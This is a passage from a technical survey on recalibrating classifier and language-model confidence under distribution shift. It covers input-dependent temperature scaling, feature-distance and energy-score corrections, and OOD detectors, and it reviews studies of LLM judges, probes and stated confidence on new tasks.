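where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $c(x)$ is the confidence before any scaling. (The name comes from physics, where $-s(x)$ corresponds to a quantity called free energy.) The logits 4, 2 and 1 have an energy score of 4.17. Subtracting 10 from each lowers the score to −5.83, although the confidence is still 0.84.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, adjust the temperature according to this score. They fit one bell curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, to the scores of inputs that the network classifies correctly, and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, to the scores of its mistakes. If $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, then

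$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(s(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(s(x)).$$

The fit needs some images from new classes, which count as mistakes. Kim and Kwon used 100 for CIFAR-10 and 3,500 for ImageNet.

With the input-dependent correction, one CIFAR-10 network had an average ECE of 4.5 points over clean images and five levels of corruption, compared with 9.3 with an ordinary temperature. The gap was smaller for the same architecture on ImageNet, at 4.9 against 5.5. Out-of-distribution detection hardly improved. The AUROC of a CIFAR-100 network separating familiar images from photographs of textures rose from 74.8% to 75.0%.

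The correction also misses inputs with very large logits, such as the multiplied noise images described earlier, because both bell curves fall to almost zero far from their centres and the temperature returns to $T_0$.

Neither method can separate the common and rare inputs of the earlier example if their logits are the same.

### Temperatures from the network's features

Two inputs with equal logits can still differ in their features, the activations in the hidden layers. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, use these to estimate how densely the training data surround an input. For each layer $l$, their method normalises the input's features and measures the distance $s_l(x)$ to the $k$-th nearest training input. A large distance means that the network saw few similar inputs in training. The temperature is then

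$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x).$$

An engineer fits the layer weights on ordinary validation data, and can apply another calibration map afterwards. Tomani and colleagues don't allow negative weights, because these would raise confidence on outliers. The method also needs stored features from the training set, though a 1% sample is enough for ImageNet.

In the earlier two-class example, the unfamiliar input had a larger logit gap than the familiar ones (6 against 4), so no fixed temperature could give it a lower confidence than theirs. Suppose instead that $T(x) = 1 + 2.5\,s(x)$, where the neighbour distance $s(x)$ is 0.4 for the familiar inputs and 1.2 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar inputs still get a temperature of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. The unfamiliar one gets a temperature of 4 and a confidence of $\sigma(6/4) = 0.82$, so a detector can flag it.

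Tomani and colleagues tested 12 networks on clean and corrupted images. Applying their method before ordinary temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for all 12. It fell from 11.5 to 6.5 points for one CIFAR-100 network, but only from 8.81 to 8.79 for one ImageNet network. For a Vision Transformer, the result was no better than leaving the network uncorrected. The method raised another CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 11.0 to 15.0 when combined with a more flexible calibration map.

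Combining distance-based and energy-based corrections doesn't always help either. When Kim and Kwon added the distance-based correction to their energy-based one, ECE on corrupted images fell from 11.9 to 9.0 points for CIFAR-100 but rose from 6.0 to 7.8 for CIFAR-10.

Normalising the features caps the temperature. If every feature vector has length 1, no two are more than 2 apart, so the temperature in the example can't exceed 6. Even at that temperature, an input with a logit gap of 60 would still get a confidence of 0.99995. This correction therefore doesn't stop confidence from approaching 1 far along a ray, where a ReLU network's logits grow without limit.

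Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, train a small network to set the temperature from an input's features. They compress the features and fit a normal distribution to each class. The small network takes the input's log-likelihood under every class and outputs a temperature. The loss on a correct prediction is lowest as $T$ approaches 0, and a high temperature is best for a wrong one, so the small network has to learn which kinds of input tend to be misclassified. Training it requires held-out data that contain mistakes, because the classifier gets nearly all of its own training data right.

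Joy and colleagues report better calibration on both familiar and shifted images. However, they don't constrain how the temperature changes as an input becomes less likely under every class, so the small network could output a high or low temperature beyond the range of the validation data.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, apply the same idea to self-driving cars, whose detectors locate objects in three dimensions from camera or laser data. They estimate the density of each object's features with a normalizing flow, a model that learns a probability distribution from examples. If $\delta(x)$ is the log-density in standard deviations above or below the calibration average, the temperature is

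$$T(x) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,\delta(x))\bigr).$$

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between $T(1-\gamma)$ and $T(1+\gamma)$. This stops extreme densities from causing extreme corrections. Before this step, the method raises very low densities to a minimum that is below almost all the densities in the training data. A slightly unusual object and a completely unfamiliar one can therefore get the same temperature.

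Under snow, fog and other simulated corruptions, using a separate temperature for each class of object lowered the camera model's calibration error from 12.3 to 10.3 points. Adding density had a smaller effect, lowering the camera model's error further to 9.7 and the laser model's from 13.4 to 13.0. Beemelmanns and colleagues also examined a natural shift, training and calibrating the camera model on scenes from Boston and testing it in Singapore. In that test, adding density to isotonic regression lowered the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

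Any method based on features depends on what the classifier has learned to represent. For example, the toaster with pointed handles could have features close to those of cats, which would make its neighbour distance small.

### Harder or more varied calibration data

An engineer can change the data used to fit the correction instead of measuring each input. In 2021, Tomani and others proposed adding noise to the validation images so that the fit would allow for more mistakes. The resulting correction suits difficult inputs, but it also applies to easy ones.

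Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, try to avoid this by fitting two maps. The first uses the ordinary validation set. The second uses a hard set that keeps all of the network's mistakes on the validation images but only one right answer for every ten mistakes. When a new batch of inputs arrives, its average confidence determines how to mix the two:

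$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new batch}}{\text{average confidence on the validation set}}.$$

For example, suppose $T_{\text{easy}}$ is 1.25 and $T_{\text{hard}}$ is 5. If average confidence falls from 0.90 on the validation set to 0.63 on the new batch, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the temperature is 1.6.

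The table compares both approaches on an ImageNet network, with spline calibration as the underlying map. The figures are ECE in percentage points. Version C of ImageNet-V2 contains easier photographs than version A.

| Test images | Ordinary validation set | Noisy validation set | Two mixed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, version C | 1.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
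| Artistic renditions | 13.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Sketches | 19.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

Adding noise helped on the three difficult sets but hurt on the two mild ones. Mixing two maps helped on all five, though the error on ImageNet-A was still very large, at 31 points.

The mixing weight has two weaknesses. It's the same for the whole batch, so if a tenth of the images are sketches, they get the same correction as the photographs. It also relies on confidence falling when accuracy does, which doesn't happen in Bahi's model of noisy node features. If confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.99 in the example above, $\alpha$ would be 1.1 and the temperature would drop to 1.16, making the network even more overconfident.

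When labelled data come from several sources, such as 20 hospitals, an engineer can learn how the best temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, first fit a separate temperature for each source, or domain. They then use linear regression to predict the temperature from an input's features, so a new input gets its own temperature even if its domain is unknown.

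One dataset contains microscope images of cells from different experiments. With calibration data from four experiments, the input-dependent correction gave a 50-layer residual network an average ECE of 5.3 points on 14 other experiments, compared with 13.8 for a single temperature. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the average was 4.6 points, compared with 5.7. The calibration data for that test included clean photographs and the mildest and strongest levels of corruption, and the test images had intermediate levels, so the new domains lay between known ones.

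Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. Apart from sampling error, it is the sum of

- the average error on the known domains, in the mixture that most resembles the new one
- half the distance between the new domain's inputs and that mixture, by a measure called $\mathcal{H}$-divergence
- the error of the best single map for both the mixture and the new domain.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance but not the last term, which depends on the right correction for the new domain. If the new domain is far from every mixture of known domains, the error bound is large.

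Outside the known domains, the linear formula can also predict a negative temperature, which makes the correction meaningless. Far along a ray, a ReLU network's features and logits both grow in proportion to distance. If the predicted temperature grows with them, confidence levels off below 1, which is an improvement on a fixed temperature. But if the regression's slope in that direction is negative, the predicted temperature eventually falls below zero.

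### Reweighting towards the inputs that arrive

An engineer with many unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting can use importance weighting to decide how much each validation input counts in the calibration fit.

Let $p(x)$ be the density of validation inputs, $q(x)$ the density of the new ones, and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss at a given temperature. The engineer would like to minimise the average loss on the new inputs, which is

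$$L_q = \int q(x) \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \ell(x,y)\, dx.$$

The labels come only from the validation data, so we have to assume that the same input has the same label frequencies in both places, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ then gives

$$L_q = \int p(x)\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(x,y)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x)\, \ell(x,y)\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

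This is an average over validation inputs, each weighted by how many times as common it is in the new place as in the validation data. One way to estimate the weight is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from validation inputs, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier correctly gives $x$ a probability $r$ of being new, then $r = q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, so $w(x) = r/(1-r)$.

In the earlier example, the model was 95% accurate on 900 common validation inputs and 45% accurate on 100 rare ones. If the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for common inputs and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for rare ones. The weighted accuracy is 70%, which is correct for the new mixture. The fitted temperature would lower confidence to 0.70, but confidence would still be the same for both kinds.

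Large weights make the estimate less reliable. The effective sample size, commonly measured as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 360 here instead of 1,000. If the validation set contained only ten rare inputs, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

If the validation set contained no rare inputs, the weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. There would also be no labels to show how accurate the network is on rare inputs, so the validation data would fit any accuracy on the new mixture from 47.5% to 97.5% equally well. Li and Hoiem (2020) make a similar point about training in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, but the loss does not constrain that probability where there are almost no training inputs.

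Importance weighting needs the validation inputs and the new inputs to overlap. If every validation image is sharp and every new image is blurred, the classifier used to estimate the weights can separate them perfectly, and no validation image has a useful weight. Reweighting helps less as the new inputs become easier to distinguish from the validation inputs. For inputs from new classes, the assumption about label frequencies also fails, because none of the known labels is correct.

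### A detector beside the classifier

An engineer can also leave the calibrated probabilities unchanged and run a separate detector based on either the energy score or the neighbour distance. An energy detector flags inputs with a low score, and a nearest-neighbour detector flags inputs whose features are far from those of every stored familiar input. The engineer can set either detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs.

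The energy score works because of a side effect of training. The loss on an input of class $y$ is $s(x) - z_y$, which doesn't change if we add the same number to every logit, so nothing in it directly sets the level of the logits. But a small step that reduces the loss by moving the logits changes the energy score in proportion to

$$p_y - \sum_{k} p_k^2.$$

A small gradient step on the logits under cross-entropy loss changes the energy score, the log-sum-exp of the logits, in proportion to the correct class's probability minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. This difference is never negative when the network classifies the input correctly, because the sum can't exceed the largest probability. Training therefore tends to raise the score on familiar inputs, but it doesn't directly lower the score on unfamiliar ones. Far from the training data, the largest logit can grow without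 limit, and the energy score grows with it. Neighbour distance without normalisation avoids this problem, but it requires storing features and searching them for each new input.

The simplest way to combine a detector with a classifier is to reject every flagged input and classify the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this treats every rejection as certain and ignores how clearly the classifier recognises the input. They add an extra class, "unknown", whose logit is a function $\tau$ of the detector's score $u(x)$, where a higher $u$ means a more unusual input:

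$$p_{\text{unknown}}(x) = \frac{e^{\tau(u(x))}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T} + e^{\tau(u(x))}}$$

The extra logit can separate the dark photograph from the toaster, even though the cat-and-dog classifier gave both pictures the same probabilities. Suppose both have scaled logits of 2 for cat and 2 for dog, and the extra logit is 0 for the dark photograph and 5 for the toaster. The dark photograph gets 47% for each animal and 6% for "unknown". The toaster gets less than 5% for each animal and 91% for "unknown".

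To fit $\tau$ without any unfamiliar data, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relabel the most unusual 5% of validation inputs as "unknown" and choose the $\tau$ with the lowest log loss on the relabelled set. The extra class gives new-class inputs a correct answer, so calibration error can be measured on them. The table shows results, in percent, for an ImageNet network with a nearest-neighbour detector. An error on a new-class image means the system failed to reject it.

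| Test images | Error, simple rejection | Error, extra class | ECE, simple rejection | ECE, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Artistic renditions of known classes | 81.4 | 82.1 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| Corrupted images of known classes | 72.7 | 73.7 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| New classes, difficult (NINCO) | 73.3 | 68.2 | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| New classes, easier (iNaturalist) | 58.5 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 14.6 |

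The extra class helped with images from new classes but slightly worsened the results on shifted images. The system still accepted about half of the easier new-class images.

The choice of detector mattered much more than the way of combining it with the classifier. With a detector based on the Mahalanobis score, simple rejection missed only 30.8% of the difficult new-class images, but its error on ordinary test images was 34.1%. The error had been 24.9% on the half of the ImageNet validation set used to choose the threshold, so the threshold did not generalize well even to the other half.

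Because the relabelled images are unusual photographs of *known* classes, a fitted value of 0.9 for the extra probability does not imply that 90% of such inputs come from new classes. The detector's threshold alone determines which images are labelled "unknown". A fully flexible $\tau$ would therefore reproduce that threshold by jumping from a very low value to a very high one, and the result would again be simple rejection. The probabilities are softer only because the shape of $\tau$ is restricted.

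### How strongly to react

Li and Hoiem tested several remedies on unfamiliar images from known classes. In one task, they trained a network to label the gender of faces aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. In two others, the test images showed new breeds of cat and dog, or new kinds of mammal, bird, fish and reptile or amphibian. They fitted all temperatures on familiar images, and the table gives the ECE on the unfamiliar ones.

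| Task | Plain network | Temperature-scaled | Ensemble of ten | Temperature-scaled ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Cat or dog | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| Kind of animal | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.080 |

The calibrated ensemble was best on all three tasks, but its ECE was still at least three times as high as on familiar images.

Li and Hoiem had expected a temperature based on novelty to do better than a fixed one. They used ODIN to give each input a novelty score between 0 and 1, and set

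$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x).$$

When $T_0$ and $T_1$ were tuned on familiar validation images, the best $T_1$ was usually zero, and the method performed about as well as a fixed temperature. When tuned for the gender task on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, it had the lowest log loss of the methods compared, at 0.297. The calibrated ensemble scored 0.313 and a fixed temperature 0.328, both tuned on the same mixture. The novelty score was informative, but its benefit was hard to detect from familiar images alone.

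In the two-class example with neighbour distances, all the familiar inputs had a distance of 0.4 and needed a temperature of 2, so any $w_0$ and $w_1$ with $w_0 + 0.4\,w_1 = 2$ fit them perfectly.

| $w_0$ | $w_1$ | Confidence on familiar inputs | Confidence on the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

In real validation data the distances vary, so the fit does favour some weights over others. But the fit reflects how distance relates to mistakes among familiar inputs, and that relationship may differ for later inputs. Requiring the weight to be positive, as Tomani and colleagues do, determines the direction of the correction but not its size. If the unfamiliar input also had a distance of 0.4, every row of the table would give it a confidence of 0.95.

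An engineer therefore has to check whether the added signal changes enough on the OOD inputs the classifier will receive. In-distribution validation can't show this. Li and Hoiem recommend collecting a small validation set from a different source, which tests the correction on at least one kind of unfamiliar input.

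## Recalibrating language models on tasks they were not calibrated for

An engineer who trains an image classifier knows what was in the training set, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a question resembles something in a large language model's training text, which is vast and often undisclosed. For recalibration, it is therefore more useful to call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different task, subject, language or group of users than the calibration set, the labelled examples used to fit the correction. If an engineer fits a temperature on trivia and applies it to mathematics, the mathematics questions are OOD even if the model was trained on plenty of mathematics.

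Questions from a task the model was not calibrated for usually have a right answer, so they count as shifted inputs. The usual remedy is to refit the correction. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) does this for each model on every new dataset and defends it as standard practice. But refitting requires labeled examples, and a general-purpose assistant may get unlabeled questions from dozens of tasks in an hour.

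### Two meanings of temperature

Most users of language models know temperature as a setting that makes text more or less varied. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. The software then divides the logits by the temperature $T$, applies the softmax and draws a token from the resulting probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro note that people usually set this sampling temperature by hand, without labelled data. A calibration temperature is fit to labelled data and changes only the probability attached to an answer.

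In the earlier example of three options with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the first option's probability from 0.84 to 0.63. If this is a calibration temperature, the model still chooses the first option and reports 63% confidence. If it is a sampling temperature, the model chooses the first option only 63% of the time, so its accuracy changes too.

High sampling temperatures can also ruin the generated text. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most models, the share of valid outputs was steady up to 1.5 and collapsed above that, whereas a calibration temperature of 3 would not have changed the outputs.

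Changing the sampling temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at each step, but can change the ranking of complete answers. Suppose a model answers "Boston" 40% of the time and starts with "New" 60% of the time, following "New" with "York" 60% of the time and "Haven" 40%. "Boston" is then the most likely answer at 40%, ahead of "New York" at 36%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reverses their order, with "New York" at about 48% and "Boston" at about 31%.

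| Complete answer | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 40% | 31% |
| New York | 36% | 48% |
| New Haven | 24% | 21% |

The most probable answer changes from Boston to New York. Temperature scaling is therefore guaranteed to preserve the predicted class for a fixed list of options, but not for text sampled token by token. For the same reason, a correction fitted on answers sampled at one temperature may not suit answers sampled at another.

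### What one correction does to each kind of score

An engineer can recalibrate several different outputs of a language model:

- **Multiple-choice probabilities.** A softmax over the logits for the letters A to D makes the model an ordinary four-class classifier. Temperature scaling keeps its answers and can slightly reorder questions by confidence.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number, such as 0.9, next to its answer. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, and a correction can only replace each with another number.
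- **A probe's estimate.** A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right.
- **The score of a judge or safety filter.** A judge is a model that grades other models' answers, and a filter estimates whether a request or response is harmful.

The last three give one number per item. As with two classes, a strictly increasing correction therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged and changes only the threshold needed. Suppose a filter blocks every request with a harm score above 0.8. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75, so unless the engineer also lowers the threshold, the filter lets through requests it used to block.

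The right threshold can vary greatly between groups of users, even without a correction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements written in different registers (styles of language). Platt scaling lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.341 to 0.135, but for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register.

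### An audit of model judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted to a judge on one task works on another. The eight tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarization, programming, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small language model answered 40 items for each task. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the model's answer was.

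The main test used eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as judges. Eight domains form 56 ordered source-target pairs, so the eight judges gave 448 transfers. Four larger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a repeat of the main test with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176.

For each transfer, the researchers fitted the correction on 24 labelled items from the source domain and tested it on 24 from the target. The other 16 target items were available for methods that need target labels. The main measures were the Brier score and log loss, because an ECE computed from 24 items is very noisy. The table gives averages for the 448 main transfers, and its last column gives the share in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

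| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature | source domain | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | source domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | source domain | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | all seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |
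| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |

In their abstract, Afrin and Shihab compare a 9% harm rate for temperature scaling fitted on target labels with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on source labels. Most of that difference comes from the scaling method, since fitting temperature scaling on target instead of source labels lowers the harm rate only from 13% to 9%.

Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its offset adapts to the share of correct answers in the source domain. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability, close to that share. Temperature scaling has no offset and can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. A high temperature only pulls every score towards 0.5.

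The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because giving every answer a score of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25, which beats the source-fitted temperature and nearly matches the best result in the table. The judges' scores were often extreme and ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 61%, so much of the gain may come from making them less extreme. Log loss also improved, by 3.87 with a source-fitted temperature and 2.56 with Platt scaling. The researchers capped scores of 1 just below 1, so a wrong answer with that score has a log loss of 13.8.

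Source-fitted Platt scaling was less useful for better judges. It raised the Brier score of the four larger judges by an average of 0.018, from an uncorrected 0.299, and made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score by 0.052, from 0.232, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by the same amount and never made it worse. The Claude result covers only one judge, but it fits the earlier finding that correcting newer image models can do harm when inputs shift.

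Afrin and Shihab also tested a decision rule that accepts answers scoring at least 0.5, with a penalty of 0.5 for each declined answer. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, so a correction can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions.

### Why a small accuracy gap is no guarantee

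A team might hope that a correction will transfer if the two domains have similar accuracy, which here means the share of candidate answers that are right. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be that share in the source and target, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ be the average corrected scores. The calibration error in the target, averaged over scores, is at least the difference between the two target averages, because opposite errors cancel only in the averages. It follows that

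$$\text{error}_t \;\ge\; |\pi_t - \mu_t| \;\ge\; |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s| - |\pi_s - \mu_s|.$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on the source task, with an average confidence score of 0.70, and 50% correctly on the target task. If its average score stays at 0.70 on the target task, its calibration error there is at least 20 points. If the average score falls to 0.50, this lower bound is 0, and the 20-point drop in accuracy may not harm calibration.

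The inequality gives only a minimum for the calibration error in the target domain, so a small accuracy gap doesn't show that a judge is still calibrated there. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75. In the source domain, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In the target domain, the two rates are swapped. Half the answers are right in each domain, so the accuracy gap is zero, but every score in the target domain is 50 percentage points away from the group's actual accuracy.

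In the experiments, the gap was also a poor predictor. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. The researchers estimated the gap and measured the change on different target items. Using the same items for both would have inflated the correlation to 0.44. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled target items was a more reliable warning sign with both sets of answers.

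Afrin and Shihab turned the inequality into a test that rejects a correction when its target error must exceed a chosen tolerance. The test allows for sampling error in every average. With 16 labels per domain, these allowances add up to about 2.7, and since an accuracy gap can't exceed 1, the test can never reject a correction. With 1,024 labels per domain, they still add up to 0.33. In simulations with that many labels and a tolerance of 0.10, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections whose target error exceeded the tolerance. A team with 16 target labels would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

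The audit covered only 40 items per domain, all in English, and the two models that wrote the answers were very small. For summaries and misconceptions, the labels came from word overlap with a reference, and a small model decided borderline cases. One judge gave no readable number for 21% of items. The researchers scored these as 0.5, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

### When the input loses evidence

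A shift can change the task, but it can also remove some of the information needed to answer. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, each with five options. The model saw 15 to 18 frames from each video in one condition and 6 in the other. It chose an answer and stated its confidence, and the system declined to answer when that confidence was below a threshold. Ortiz did not fit a temperature, so the experiment tests whether stated confidence means the same thing when the model sees fewer frames.

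| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| Questions answered at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.8 points, perhaps because six frames are enough for many of the questions, and lowered its confidence by 3.2. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model's confidence does not reflect missing evidence, but calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The error rate among accepted answers stayed the same, so the threshold transferred well on average. In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, the model switches to a wrong answer about two dogs, but its confidence drops from 1.00 to 0.70, below the threshold of 0.71, so the system would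 have declined to answer.

The stable average hides changes in opposite directions. On descriptive questions, such as where something is, the system still answered 81% of the time, but its error rate rose from 7% to 14%. On questions about the order of events, it answered fewer (40% instead of 53%), and its error rate fell from 17% to 7.5%. Each error rate is based on only 3 to 11 errors, but together they illustrate that calibration is an average. A user who asked only descriptive questions would have seen the threshold become less reliable.

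A second experiment gives better evidence of overconfidence. It used the model's probabilities for the letters A to E instead of its stated confidence. When the frames came only from the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell from 87.1% to 86.1%, so overconfidence rose from 4.7 to 8.8 points. With frames only from the second half, it was 8.5 points. A temperature fitted on complete videos would have corrected roughly the first 4.7 points and left much of the rest.

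### From one set of tasks to another

Other experiments have tested corrections on new tasks directly, and the results vary between models. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They also fitted a second temperature on questions of the same kind as the test questions. The table gives the ECE for four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

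| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

For OLMo 2, the temperature fitted on Alpaca worked as well as one fitted on similar questions. It improved Mistral's calibration a little and made the other two models' calibration worse. A single temperature could calibrate each model quite well, but fitting on Alpaca often gave the wrong one, probably because Alpaca contains written responses rather than lettered options. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration of the next token from calibration of answers to questions, and a temperature that suits one may not suit the other.

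*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Platt and temperature scaling improved calibration outside the original domain for Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3, but did not significantly improve it for Llama 3.1.

Recalibration has transferred better between languages. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to recalibrate models without correctness labels. The method samples two answers to each question, records whether they agree, and uses isotonic regression to map the model's average token probability to the rate of agreement. A second version first trains a small classifier on the model's activations to predict agreement, then recalibrates the classifier's output in the same way. The table shows the average ECE, measured against correctness,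 when the calibration and test questions came from different languages or datasets.

| Shift | Uncorrected token probabilities | Recalibrated token probabilities | Recalibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Other mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Other question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Recalibrating the token probabilities cut the error by 40% across languages but raised it across mathematics datasets. The same method had an error of 0.045 on mathematics when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, so the failure came from the change of dataset. The classifier was better in all three rows, perhaps because activations carry information that a single token probability lacks. Neither version can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, since its answers would then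 agree.

Probes can transfer well too. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on one collection of comparisons to estimate whether a judge had picked the better of two responses, then tested them on two others. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the probes' ECE was between 0.048 and 0.135 for six judges, and the judges' own stated confidence was worse in every case, at 0.107 to 0.263. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.007 to 0.078, compared with 0.067 to 0.190 for the probes.

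The judges' stated confidence tended to be high on both sets, which happened to match their high accuracy on the easier one. The probes' confidence was too low on that set. A team that sends doubtful verdicts to human reviewers might accept underconfidence, because the main result is extra reviewing.

A probe can also lose its ability to rank answers, and recalibration can't restore it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model answers, whether it will be right. For six models, the AUROC was between 73% and 88% on questions about which country a city is in, but between 50% and 60% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 50%, an increasing correction can do no better than give every answer roughly the model's average accuracy.

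Some of these failures come from cues that work only on the training set, such as the length of an answer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) removed such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither length nor the added word was informative by itself. For one small model, this barely changed the AUROC on the trivia questions used for training (76%, versus 77% for an ordinary probe), but raised it from 54% to 65% on questions about obscure subjects. Across three models and two new datasets, the method did better than the ordinary probe in five of six cases.

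### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small additional network to predict a separate temperature for each task. The network is trained on labelled data from several tasks. It can then predict a temperature for a new task from the language model's internal features, without labels for that task.

Whether Thermometer works on later models is an open question. Jin and colleagues cite it but don't include it in their comparison. The judge audit tested a simpler related method, which fits a single temperature on all the other domains together. This lowered the average Brier score slightly more than a temperature fitted on one domain, but it made more of the transfers worse (17% compared with 13%).

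Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on any method that uses only unlabelled data from the new task. Two versions of a task could have identical questions, answers and judge scores, but with 25% of the answers right in one version and 75% in the other. The method must give the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A predicted temperature can be accurate only if scores relate to correctness in the new task much as they do in the training tasks, and checking this requires some labels from the new task.
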